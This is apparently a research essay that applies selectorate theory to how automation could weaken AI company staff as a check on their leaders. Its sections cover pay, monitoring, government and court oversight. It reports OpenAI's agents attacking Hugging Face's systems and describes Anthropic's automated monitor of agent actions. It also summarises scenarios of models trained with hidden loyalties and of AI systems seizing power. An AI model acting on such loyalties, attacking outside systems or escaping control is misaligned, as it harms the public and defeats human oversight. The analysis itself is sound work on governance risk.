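OpenAI also asked its researchers who had thought of the main ideas in its recent models. They credited people with all the main ideas in GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some pretraining researchers (who work on the first and largest stage of training) said they had developed ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent. One said an idea began to work well only after the agent suggested a change. Researchers working on later training and on safety still credited people with all the ideas.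 Ideas are therefore the part of research where companies depend most on people, but one researcher had no confidence that this would last.

### Running and securing the systems

OpenAI's figures only partly fit the common expectation that AI will replace routine operations first and researchers later. The table gives the share of tasks that agents completed on their own, combining OpenAI's figures with two more from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

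| Task | Completed by agents alone |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Creating environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing the code that serves models to users | 25% |

AI agents can monitor a training run, but they are much less reliable at starting one or building the software that customers use. Agents did better at analysis (58%) than at building research infrastructure (43%), according to TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. The people who keep the systems running may therefore stay essential longer than many junior researchers. A company would also notice their absence soonest, because a failing service needs immediate repair, while a research project can wait a month.

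Over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed in the six months to July needed at least one human intervention. The 35% figure for October was calculated differently, so the difference between the two doesn't show a trend. By either figure, people still do much of the work on longer tasks.

Security is harder to hand over to AI agents because the company also has to guard against the agents. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI shut down the service it used for training, restored it with tighter restrictions, and paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. Its staff's documented work on safety and alignment (making models behave as intended) rose by 77% between January and September, partly through hiring and partly because existing researchers switched to it.

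Anthropic has already automated most of the monitoring of its AI agents. In August it had about 30,000 agents at work at any one time on its most-used internal platform, and an automatic monitor checked every action before it took effect. The monitor made more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one action in 47,000, or at least 21,000 in total. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person. A handful of people could read that many, so Anthropic needs very few employees for this work, but the ones it has are unusually hard to do without.

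### Headcount, pay and retention

Anthropic has kept hiring, which suggests that it still needs people. It took in $33 billion in revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and its revenue per employee over the past year was $6.6 million, up from $1.4 million the year before. These figures imply a workforce of at least 5,000, compared with roughly 2,000 a year earlier. The estimates rely on rounded numbers, but Anthropic almost certainly grew a great deal while Claude took over writing its code. OpenAI had 770 employees in November 2023 and, according to The Wall Street Journal, about 4,000 by the end of 2025.

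Having more employees doesn't give each one more power. In a survey of 101 OpenAI research staff, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the best coding agents for three months. Asked separately about computing power, the median respondent would give up 30%. In another poll, 27 of 28 researchers would rather work with OpenAI's newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. The questions were hypothetical, and respondents didn't have to name the colleagues they would lose. Still, the answers suggest that researchers regard many colleagues as replaceable, at least for a while.

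Pay shows that AI companies still depend on some of their staff. Altman said in June 2025 that Meta had offered signing bonuses of $100 million to some OpenAI employees. Amodei said that summer that Anthropic wouldn't respond to such offers with special deals for individuals, because that would be unfair to other employees. OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, according to The Wall Street Journal. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, estimated that year that 80% of Anthropic's hires were still there after two years, compared with 67% of OpenAI's. These figures mostly predate the jump in what agents can do. A fall in such offers would be one of the clearest signs that companies had come to need researchers less.

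Agents are getting expensive too. In October the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at customer prices. Over 250 working days that would be $600,000, less than the average stock award. At the 90th percentile, daily use was worth $23,000, or nearly $6 million a year, far more than most researchers earn. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower than its list prices, but it may already spend more on its heaviest users' agents than on the researchers themselves.

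### Has management changed course because of staff?

Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, argues that staff objections have achieved a remarkable amount for modest effort, partly because companies fear that employees will come to see them as "the bad guys", which would make it harder to keep and hire talented people. He is urging employees to object more, so he has some incentive to be optimistic about the results. Staff objections since 2023 have had mixed results.

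OpenAI backed down over its exit terms in May 2024, probably more because of bad press than pressure from its staff. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led its team for controlling smarter-than-human AI, resigned that month, and OpenAI disbanded the team. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reports that several researchers who worked on safeguards left OpenAI and Anthropic within about a week in February 2026. Such departures have had little visible effect, probably because people who resign separately rarely present a demand that a manager could accept.

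Staff have since acted together across companies. Pacing the Frontier, an open letter on the speed of AI development, had more than 1,100 signatories when it appeared in July 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. They may have done so under pressure from the letter, but they weren't necessarily giving anything up, since it is easy to agree that everyone should slow down together. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic doesn't intend to slow down on its own.

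Jacob Coxon's resignation in September is the best candidate for a case of staff influencing AI companies. Coxon had worked at OpenAI since 2023, moved to Anthropic in May 2026 and left four months later, accusing AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Colleagues still at Anthropic publicly supported his warning (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Days later Amodei published an essay calling for regulation and an industry-wide slowdown, and Altman also urged a slower pace (Ghaffary, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*).

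The timing suggests that Coxon and his colleagues influenced Amodei, though the Hugging Face attack had already given him a reason to write. The practical change was that Anthropic agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company, a real concession that doesn't oblige it to slow down. OpenAI did pause some of its training in the summer, but in response to its agents' attack rather than a staff campaign.

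Protests over military work go back further. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, a promise it dropped in February 2025. In 2024 nearly 200 employees of Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, asked Google to end its military contracts, and Time reported that August that the employees had received no meaningful response.

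About 5% of the relevant staff signed each of these letters, so the number of signatures doesn't explain why only the first worked. The more likely explanation is that Maven was a small contract and cheap to give up. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff signed a letter in 2023, but even they had help from Microsoft's offer to hire them.

New York Magazine interviewed eight former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in October 2026, and 虎嗅网's *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (2026) summarises what they said. One reason for leaving was opposition to military work. Another complaint was that leaders listened carefully and promised changes that never came. Internal pressure failed for these people, but employees who got what they wanted had less reason to leave and so were less likely to be interviewed.

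### Knowing enough to object

A single researcher who understands what a company is about to do can object by warning colleagues, regulators or the press, as Coxon did. Staff should therefore keep this role longer than their others, because a company that automates nine-tenths of its research may still employ somebody who can see a problem and describe it. But that person has to understand the work and be allowed to talk about it.

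Automation may weaken employees' understanding of their own work. One Anthropic employee said in May that they hadn't written any code for about five months. Another described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". More than a tenth of OpenAI's researchers supervise sixteen agents at their busiest, and they probably know less about each experiment than someone who runs only one experiment.

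Employees also have less to do with each other. OpenAI's researchers now post fewer questions in one of the main channels for asking other teams for help, and one team stopped holding help sessions because so few people came. An employee at Anthropic said Claude has replaced small favours between colleagues, which used to leave them slightly indebted to each other and more aware of each other. Lipset and his co-authors argued that close social ties helped an opposition organise in the printers' union. If the same is true at AI companies, staff who ask an agent instead of a colleague may find it harder to organise a letter like the one of 2023, though there is no direct evidence of this yet.

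Companies can also punish people for talking. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, whom it suspected of leaking details of its model designs to an outside safety researcher. It had asked them to unlock their personal phones. OpenAI says it fired them for breaking its rules on sensitive information, "not for raising safety concerns or speaking out", according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

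The three dispute this account and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. They had been warning colleagues about possible new designs that could make AI more capable but harder to understand. Current models write out much of their reasoning in words, which lets people check it, and the researchers wanted the industry to preserve this. OpenAI's research leaders say they agree, and that preserving it requires a commitment from the whole industry, including OpenAI. Management may have accepted the argument in principle, but it also showed the remaining staff what could happen to people who take such concerns outside the company.

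Outside evaluators can't easily replace these employees. Anthropic has given METR's staff access similar to that of its own employees, but it told its employees not to share model designs with them because of the risk of leaks. OpenAI ran a trial with METR and Redwood Research, and METR says OpenAI redacted some of the findings METR could share. For now, the employees working on a dangerous new design are the people best placed to object to it.

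## What does the theory predict if staff stop being essential?

If agents could do the rest of the work at an AI company, its head would have much less to fear from a letter like the one OpenAI's staff signed in 2023. Selectorate theory suggests this would change how she spends the company's money, whose wishes she considers and how safe her job is. The formula from the earlier company example gives a rough idea of how large these changes could be.

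### The formula applied to staff

AI agents enlarge the selectorate (S), the pool of possible replacements, when they let many more people do a job that still needs a person. They shrink the winning coalition (W) when a job no longer needs anybody. So far AI has mostly enlarged the selectorate, since the companies still need their staff as a group.

With the same inputs as before (δ = 0.9 and p = 12), the share of resources that a leader must spend to stay in office is

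m/R = 1 / [1 + 9 × (1 − W/S) × 12/(W + 12)]²

The table applies this to a company with $100 million to allocate and 770 employees, OpenAI's headcount in November 2023. It leaves out directors and investors to isolate the effect of the staff. The figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured them at a real company.

| Whom the leader needs | W | S | Share of resources she must spend | Private goods per member |
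|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly all the staff | 700 | 770 | 97% | $2,300 |
| Half the staff | 385 | 770 | 77% | $6,100 |
| A hundred employees | 100 | 770 | 30% | $32,000 |
| Ten employees, whom anyone on the staff could replace | 10 | 770 | 3% | $160,000 |
| Ten experts from a pool of 24 | 10 | 24 | 7% | $365,000 |
| Ten experts from a pool of 12 | 10 | 12 | 30% | $1,650,000 |
| Six experts from a pool of 12 | 6 | 12 | 6% | $694,000 |

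A leader who needs 700 of her 770 employees must spend about 97% of the company's resources, and more than 98% of that goes to public goods. For staff, public goods include growth in the value of the shares they all hold and a safety rule that most of them want. If she needs only ten people, and anyone on the staff could fill those places, she must spend about 3%. She can then ignore what most employees want and use the remaining resources as she likes.

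If only 12 people could fill the ten places, she must instead spend about 30%, roughly what she would spend if she needed a hundred ordinary employees, and each expert gets ten times as much as a replaceable insider would. So a few irreplaceable experts could each hold more power than any employee did before, even as most of their colleagues lose theirs. But this depends heavily on the pool staying small, because her spending falls to 7% if it grows from 12 people to 24.

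Two of these cases, 700 out of 770 and ten out of 12, break the condition that W should be no more than about half of S. Above that limit, a leader can block a rival by keeping a minority loyal, 71 employees in the first case and three experts in the second. This works if the staff are voters, but it works badly if she needs them to do the work. A chief executive with three of the ten experts she needs would keep her title, but her company couldn't function. The model doesn't cover such a standoff, so the 97% and 30% figures are less reliable than the others. Within the limit, six experts out of 12 cost her only 6%, though each still gets over four times as much as a replaceable insider.

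Even the ten experts wouldn't necessarily gain. Spending on public goods falls from about $96 million when the leader needs 700 people to about $14 million when she needs only the experts. Under the illustration's satisfaction function, each expert ends up about 18% less satisfied than an ordinary coalition member was before, despite getting 700 times as much in private goods. The company's resources would have to grow by about half to make up for this. Anthropic's revenue grew by nearly that much in a single quarter of 2026, so automation could easily leave the experts better off. To make up the loss for colleagues who had dropped out of the coalition, resources would have to grow about sevenfold. If the experts were easy to replace, resources would have to grow about 74-fold, because the leader would spend even less on public goods.

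If staff were no longer in the coalition, it would still include the directors, founders and suppliers who can remove or ruin a chief executive. The formal rules would therefore matter more than they did in 2023, when the staff overrode them.

### Predictions that evidence could contradict

The theory makes four predictions about a company whose staff become less essential, and outsiders or employees could look for signs of each.

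| Prediction | Sign to look for | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards go to fewer people | The best-paid few percent of staff receive a growing share of stock awards | The typical award keeps pace with the largest awards while agents take over more work |
| The leader's job is safer | Leaders survive scandals and failures that would once have cost them the job | Staff force a leader out, or bring one back, after agents already do most of the work |
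| The leader spends more at her own discretion | More large projects that few investors or staff support, and more deals with the leader's other businesses | A growing share of resources goes on dividends, share buybacks or grants to all staff |
| Staff objections have less effect | Management makes fewer or cheaper concessions to objections with similar support | Management gives up something expensive under pressure from staff alone |

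The prediction about pay is the easiest to check but the least useful. Listed American companies must publish the pay of their median employee, so Anthropic will have to do so in time. But the median can rise simply because a company has stopped hiring junior people. Ordinary labour economics also predicts that pay will fall for people whose work an agent can do, regardless of leaders' efforts to stay in office. Evidence specific to selectorate theory would have to be more political, such as special grants to a few senior people shortly before a contested decision.

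The prediction that a leader's job becomes safer needs a correction for companies, because staff can protect a chief executive from the board. In November 2023 OpenAI's staff sided with Sam Altman, and the board failed to keep him out largely because nobody else could run the company without them. If AI agents had been doing the work, Emmett Shear could have taken over a functioning company, and the directors would have had much less reason to give in. The loyalty norm is weak among directors, so it would not have protected Altman either.

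Automating staff should make a leader safer if staff are the main threat to her, but less safe if they protect her from the board. Zuckerberg and Musk control their boards and can hardly become safer. Altman and Amodei depend on directors whom other people can choose, so the theory's simple prediction that automation makes leaders safer could fail at their companies. Altman may have more to lose from automating his staff than any other leader.

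Outsiders can't easily identify discretionary spending. An AI company that spends almost everything on computing power may be following its leader's personal vision or simply trying to keep up with competitors. Listed companies must disclose large deals with their executives' other businesses, which gives outsiders one narrow but reliable sign of discretionary spending. The theory also doesn't predict how a leader will use the money, so companies should differ more as staff lose influence. If they became more alike, competition would probably be a better explanation than the size of the coalition.

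Management was already ignoring many staff objections before automation could have been the reason. Google gave up a military contract after its staff protested in 2018 but gave a similar letter no meaningful response in 2024, when agents could do very little of the signatories' work. A decline in responsiveness since 2018 is therefore not evidence that automation caused it. A fair comparison would match objections by the number of signatories and the cost of the concession.

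Comparing groups of staff inside one company would test the theory better than comparing different years. OpenAI's agents are far better at monitoring training runs than at writing the code that serves models to users. If the theory is right, staff who write that code should keep their influence over management longer than colleagues who monitor training, even if they earn no more. Researchers would need a company's internal records to test this.

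In the 2004 company model, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's reasoning about fraud also implies that a leader who no longer depends on staff should be more candid about failures than one who depends on a dozen irreplaceable experts. Their company data gave this part of the theory only mixed support, so it would be unwise to count on that candour.

### Power without other people's cooperation

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, makes the most detailed argument about what a leader could do without staff. It is about illegal seizures of state power, but they think the heads of AI companies are among the people who might attempt one. Anyone who has seized power so far has needed many people to cooperate, including soldiers to obey orders and officials to keep the government running, and any of them could refuse or warn others. If AI systems could do all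 this work, the plotters would no longer need those people's consent.

Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways this could happen. In one, a leader replaces people with AI systems that are openly loyal to him alone. A head of state could do this in an army or a civil service. In selectorate terms, this simply reduces W, because systems that won't defect replace supporters who might have.

Hidden loyalties are more relevant to AI companies. The head of a company could have its models trained to serve his interests secretly while behaving normally in every test. Governments and armies would then buy and install systems that would side with him when it mattered. Today he would need several researchers to build such a model and keep it secret. If AI agents did the research, he might need nobody, and models with hidden loyalties could help pass their loyalties on to their successors. Selectorate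 theory has no term for this, since the leader would be gaining supporters inside organisations he doesn't lead.

The remaining danger is that a few people inside a company might have exclusive use of systems far better than anyone else's at hacking, designing weapons, planning or persuasion. The group could then do more without adding members. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of how companies use their most advanced systems internally before release, describes a scenario in which an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to their company's next system. In that scenario the trusted researchers are the winning coalition, and the executive has good reason to keep them few and well rewarded.

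All three routes require AI much more capable and reliable than today's. By Anthropic's own measure, none of its research yet runs without human involvement. Davidson and his co-authors also describe what would become possible, which is little evidence of how likely any particular executive is to try it. Selectorate theory doesn't show that either, because it assumes that leaders want to keep their jobs, and a chief executive can be very attached to her job without wanting to rule a country.

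In the formula, automation lets a leader spend less on supporters while the company keeps doing the same things. Davidson and his co-authors add that staff also limit what the company can do, because some projects need people who would refuse to work on them. Automation could therefore let a leader both spend less on loyalty and start those projects.

### Who applies selectorate theory to AI?

Several other writers make similar arguments, but few use selectorate theory. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse cite *The Logic of Political Survival* for the claim that even dictators rely on supporters who can abandon them. They argue that loyal automated armies and bureaucracies would let leaders rely on a much smaller coalition. They also note that a regime could save a copy of a perfectly loyal AI model and keep replacing its AI workforce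 with fresh copies, so the workforce's loyalty need never weaken. In selectorate theory's terms, such a leader would not have to give her AI supporters any benefits to keep their support.

*On selectorate theory and the narrowing window*, a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicts without a model or data that political systems will favour smaller groups as AI reduces the number of people in a winning coalition. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper about whether an AI system with a fixed goal would let people overrule it, cites the theory only as an analogy. These works apply the theory to dictators, political systems and an AI's goals, but not to a company's staff.

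Other writers reach the same conclusion by arguing that powerful people treat others well because they need them. The Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) argues in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* that owners, skilled workers and labourers have depended on one another throughout history, and that capable AI and robots would break this dependence. Elites would then have an incentive to undo reforms such as public education. Carvalho calls this a tail risk, an unlikely but very bad outcome.

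*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes the same dependence in government, where officials apply rules with some discretion and even totalitarian states need people to staff their security services. Companies depend on their staff in a milder way, since an employee can work slowly on a project she dislikes or interpret an instruction generously. The formula omits this everyday influence because it counts only people whose withdrawal would bring the leader down. AI agents that carry out instructions exactly would end that influence well before they replaced the last essential employee.

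The closest historical evidence comes from states with oil or other income that doesn't come from taxpayers. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) cites a 2001 study by Michael Ross for the finding that states which depend little on their citizens' taxes tend to be less accountable to them, and extends the reasoning to institutions that no longer need human work. An AI company whose agents earned nearly all its revenue would resemble an oil state in this respect. The comparison is limited because oil wealth usually belongs to whoever holds the government, while a company's profits legally belong to its shareholders.

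The LessWrong post *The main impact from automated AI production concentration* argues that having fewer people in AI research means fewer whistleblowers and less internal scrutiny, and that small groups are easier to capture, coerce or corrupt and more prone to rash decisions. Selectorate theory covers only part of this, since it assumes that the leader knows what she wants and that supporters accept or reject it. A company of ten insiders could make worse decisions than a company of 700 even if its head had the best intentions.

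Hadshar expects the change to be hard to see. In an interview introduced by Zershaaneh Qureshi, she argues that law, elections, public pressure and the threat of strikes could survive on paper but stop having much effect. The equivalent at a company would be a staff letter that management answers politely and in full but doesn't act on. Counting letters or town-hall meetings would therefore miss the change, which would show only in the decisions that followed.

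*Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, ranks the problem among the world's most pressing and lists automation as a main reason to worry. But it advises most people to keep the risk in mind rather than work on it directly, because badly executed plans could backfire at this early stage.

### Could the remaining staff become more powerful?

Automation might raise the value of the staff who remain. If agents could do only nine-tenths of the work, the company's output would depend on the people who did the rest, and each of them would control far more of it than an employee does now. Human code review at Anthropic has already become a bottleneck of this kind. Carvalho cites the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who argue that a technology's effect on wages depends partly on whether it replaces workers or makes them more useful. Ten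 people can also agree on a demand more easily than 700 can, so a small group of experts might bargain better than the whole staff did.

The formula supports this objection as long as the pool of experts stays small. That is doubtful, because the more a company pays experts for bottleneck work, the more reason it has to train other people to do it or to automate it too. Even great skill doesn't protect people if a new technology makes it unnecessary. Carvalho's example is the samurai, whose position in Japanese society collapsed once conscripted peasants had modern rifles.

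The experts' power might also have less effect on company policy than the staff's power had. A leader can satisfy ten people with money, but she can only afford to satisfy 700 through things they all share. If the ten accept the money, she can do as she likes on everything else. But some employees care more about policy than pay, as Daniel Kokotajlo showed when he refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. If two or three of the ten essential people were like him, the leader would have to change her policies to keep them, and those few could achieve more than hundreds of signatures.

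The influence of staff may then depend on who holds the last essential jobs. A leader who expected this would try to fill those jobs with people who agreed with her. Personal affinity would then matter more than the size of the winning coalition (W).

### Does competition limit the leader?

Customers can switch to another company's model, investors can refuse to provide more money, and researchers can work for a competitor. The illustration leaves out these constraints. At a company that needs as much outside money as OpenAI does, the leader's real discretion must be far smaller than 97%.

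But competition mostly punishes choices that customers and investors notice. Dropping a safety test might even help a company in the short run by letting it release its next model earlier. Competition for staff also protects them only while some company needs them. If all the leading companies automated the same jobs at about the same time, outside offers would disappear, and an employee who threatened to leave would have nowhere comparable to go.

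Carvalho thinks the danger that a few AI companies will dominate the economy depends on how hard it is for competitors to catch up. In his view, the danger that elites will stop needing other people doesn't depend on this, because every competitor could stop needing them too. Competition policy might therefore keep five AI companies in business without giving the staff of any of them more influence.

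Competition could also weaken. In a toy example from MacAskill and Moorhouse, growth keeps accelerating and one group is slightly ahead of another on the same path. The leading group's economy is about 20 times as large as the other's at one point and about 150 times as large one period later. Nothing like this has happened among AI companies, and rivals can copy methods and hire away staff. But a company with such a lasting lead would face little competition.

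### Who would the new essential people be?

Automation could create new essential people while it removes old ones. Someone has to control the company's model weights, the files that contain a trained model, which anyone with enough computing power could run. Others guard the systems against intruders, approve what the agents may do or keep the data centres running. A security chief who could lock everyone out of the weights might be more dangerous to a chief executive than all the researchers combined. The chief executive might have to accept that danger, like the dictators in the model by Liu and his co-authors.

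*Human-AI Mutualism* offers some support for this from a different kind of model, in which people bargain with increasingly capable AI systems. A small elite that controls what AI depends on, such as computing and its supply chain, stays better off than it was before AI until the systems are nearly independent. The rest of the population loses its position much earlier unless the AI is closely aligned with its interests, partly because its members can replace one another more easily than the elite's members can. The model is about leverage over AI rather than over a chief executive, but the reasoning is close to that of W and S.

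This objection is probably right that the coalition would never shrink to nothing. But most staff would gain little from that, because the new essential people would be few, and a leader can reward a few people privately. She can also divide their duties so that no single person controls anything vital, or give the most sensitive posts to relatives and old friends. There is no public record of a security or infrastructure team at an AI company using its position against its own chief executive, so nobody knows how well such a team could restrain one.

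The suppliers of computing power are better placed, because they have their own resources and a chief executive can't replace them quickly or reward them with a promotion. But they mainly want to sell more computing power, so they would have little reason to defend employees who wanted their AI company to slow down.

### What if rivals could keep their promises?

Advanced AI could weaken an incumbent's advantage by making her rivals' promises believable. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI could let people make strongly binding commitments, such as agreements enforced by a system that both parties trust. They discuss this as a way for powerful groups to lock in their values, but it could also help an incumbent's rivals.

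If a rival could guarantee defectors their places, their chance of exclusion in the formula would fall from 1 − W/S to zero. The incumbent would then have to spend all the company's resources to stay in office, even if she needed the support of only ten people. This would reverse the prediction that automation leaves leaders with more to spend as they choose.

The effect would probably be weaker in companies than in dictatorships, because corporate rivals can already offer binding contracts. An incumbent could also use the same technology to make her supporters promise never to defect. The outcome would then depend on who got supporters to sign first, and the incumbent would have a head start.

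### Would AI systems refuse?

An AI system might refuse harmful orders, as some employees do. Companies already train their models to decline certain requests, and a model has no salary to lose and doesn't seek a board seat. If thousands of copies of the same model did a company's work, they might all refuse the same order at once, which human workforces have rarely done. On this view, a chief executive who replaced her staff with such systems would depend on supporters whose loyalty she could no longer buy.

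The company decides what its models refuse. A chief executive who controlled the training could remove a refusal that got in her way, and if agents did the training, she might not need to explain the change. The refusals therefore protect other people only as long as somebody other than the leader has a say in them. A model that declined to help with an illegal plan would limit what the chief executive could do, but it wouldn't have a say in who leads the company, and its refusal wouldn't remove her or make her listen to her staff.

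The behaviour of current agents gives little guidance. Agents that go beyond their orders, as OpenAI's did when they attacked Hugging Face, might also fail to carry out a leader's bad orders, but there is no reason to expect their disobedience to serve the interests of staff or the public.

A commenter under *AI-Enabled Coups* on LessWrong gives a better reason for leaders to hesitate. Someone who tries to seize power with AI has to trust the AI, and can't easily use people to control it at the same time. The commenter concludes that such an attempt would make it very easy for AI systems with goals of their own to take power. A chief executive who does without staff has the same problem on a smaller scale. Her agents might have goals that nobody intended, or a hidden loyalty planted by a former employee or a foreign government, and she would have few people left who could find out. A cautious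 chief executive might therefore keep some people in essential posts even after agents could do their work.

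## Who or what could check AI company leaders in place of staff?

If AI agents leave staff with little power over the head of an AI company, others would have to restrain her. The main candidates are investors, suppliers of chips and computing power, governments, courts, and the outside evaluators who have begun to work inside the companies. A few of them could remove her, others could withhold something she needs, and the rest could only tell people what she is doing. This last group is outside her winning coalition (W), although a damaging report may change the mind of someone inside it.

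| Candidate | Could they remove her? | What could they withhold? | What do they mostly want? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors | Rarely, because founders, a foundation or a trust choose most directors | New money | Returns |
| Chip and cloud suppliers | No | Computing power, if their contracts allow it | Sales |
| Governments | Only for certain offences | Contracts, and any licences the law requires | Whatever keeps their own leaders in office |
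| Courts | Very rarely, at someone else's request | Profits, and permission to continue a practice | To apply the law |
| Outside evaluators | No | Their good name | Access and accurate findings |

### Investors and suppliers

OpenAI needs outside money more than the other frontier AI companies do, and after its March 2026 fundraising it still had to find about $158 billion by 2030. In principle, investors could refuse to provide it until the company changed its safety practices or replaced its chief executive.

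In practice, investors are competing to invest in AI companies. California attracted $366 billion in AI venture capital in 2026, according to an August report described in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Half of that, about $183 billion, was linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. This probably includes OpenAI's March round, but it is still more than OpenAI needs to find over the next four years. An investor who insists on conditions can expect the company to take someone else's money, so each investor is about as replaceable as a coalition member in a large selectorate (S). Investors would quickly become harder to replace if enthusiasm for AI faded, as it did for WeWork.

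Investors would also use their power mainly to protect their returns, as they did in November 2023 when they helped bring Altman back. They have good reason to object to accidents that lead to lawsuits or frighten customers, but much less reason to object to harm to outsiders.

Suppliers of computing power could stop a company's work more abruptly than investors, but they want to sell more computing power. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, wants AI development to continue at full speed, according to The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts*. Suppliers who agreed with each other to cut off a reckless customer might also face legal trouble. Plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits accusing AI companies of coordinating to "pace" development, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's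 summary.

A government could order suppliers to act, which would solve both problems. The United States already restricts sales of advanced chips to China, but it has not publicly used the same method to make an American AI company behave more safely.

### What governments have done

Governments can sometimes remove the head of a company. In September 2018 the SEC sued Elon Musk over a misleading tweet about Tesla and asked a court to bar him from running any public company. He settled within two days, giving up Tesla's chairmanship for three years but remaining chief executive. The SEC's power depends on breaches of securities law, so it wouldn't cover a chief executive who took reckless risks with AI without misleading investors. American bank regulators have broader power and can, in serious cases, remove a bank's officers for unsafe practices. An AI regulator with that power could remove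 Zuckerberg or Musk, which nobody inside their companies can do.

The federal government has so far chosen a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised internal controls on their models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an independent external auditor, and an independent committee of the board to oversee both. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism.

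CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the White House and the six companies set the first deadlines. The table compares these deadlines with the companies' earlier pledges on outside evaluators.

| Promise | Who made it | Progress by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators with employee-like access | Anthropic | Working for one evaluator, METR, with some exclusions |
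| Outside evaluators with employee-like access | OpenAI | Four agreements with narrower access |
| Internal team and external auditor | The accord's six signatories | Due by 31 December 2026 |
| Minimum standards for internal controls | The accord's six signatories | Due by 31 January 2027 |
| Meeting of an independent board committee | The accord's six signatories | A target of 31 January 2027 |

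The board committee could be a check at OpenAI or Anthropic, where the chief executive doesn't choose most of the directors. At Meta and SpaceX, it could tell the founder about a problem but couldn't make him fix it.

Ten AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have joined six governments in the Paris call for AI safety and security, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. They agreed to allow some independent testing and to shut down systems that go wrong. It isn't clear how anyone would enforce these commitments, and the United States, China, Google and Meta haven't signed.

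American states have passed binding laws, though these mostly help people pass on information. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees whose job is to assess or manage serious safety risks when they report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager who can deal with it. It doesn't protect other employees, or reports to outside evaluators or the press. Illinois's SB 315 requires safety audits, and new California laws create a process for validating AI auditors. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would require independent evaluation.

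OpenAI's firing of three safety researchers in the autumn shows how little SB 53 may cover. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports their claim that they spoke to outsiders in coordination with board members and senior executives. Even if they are right, SB 53 would probably not protect those conversations. The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to drop its plans for outside evaluators, but OpenAI went ahead with the plans.

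### Courts

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, alleges that the company broke consumer protection law and created a public nuisance by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. He counts 80 known incidents, according to CNA's *California sues OpenAI over AI models’ cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies*. OpenAI says he is singling it out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified.

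Bonta wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from them, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Neither remedy would remove Altman. Giving up profits may have little effect on a company that spends far more than it earns. A court order to change its testing would matter more, since OpenAI couldn't avoid it by finding another investor.

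The companies are public benefit corporations, but this status gives outsiders little power to enforce their missions. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue directors for neglecting the stated public purpose, and they must together own at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, at least $2 million worth if that is less. Someone harmed by an AI system can sue over the harm but can't enforce the company's mission.

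Selectorate theory also applies to the officials who bring such cases. Bonta, California's attorney general, needs the votes of millions of people, so he gains from protecting things they all share. The AI boom has helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus, which gives its leaders a reason not to antagonise the companies, but Bonta still sued. The federal record is also mixed. The administration praises self-policing, but the Federal Trade Commission is investigating several AI companies and is expected to demand documents and testimony.

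### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Altman followed Amodei in pledging to host outside evaluators with employee-level access. Anthropic has come closer to keeping this pledge. Six METR employees have offices, company hardware and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public. These terms are clearly better than those for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), under which the participating companies approved what non-public information METR could disclose.

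The agreement excludes customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. The architecture exclusion matters because the fired OpenAI researchers were worried about new model designs. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access. SecureBio is reviewing Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological risks, but needs the company's approval to publish.

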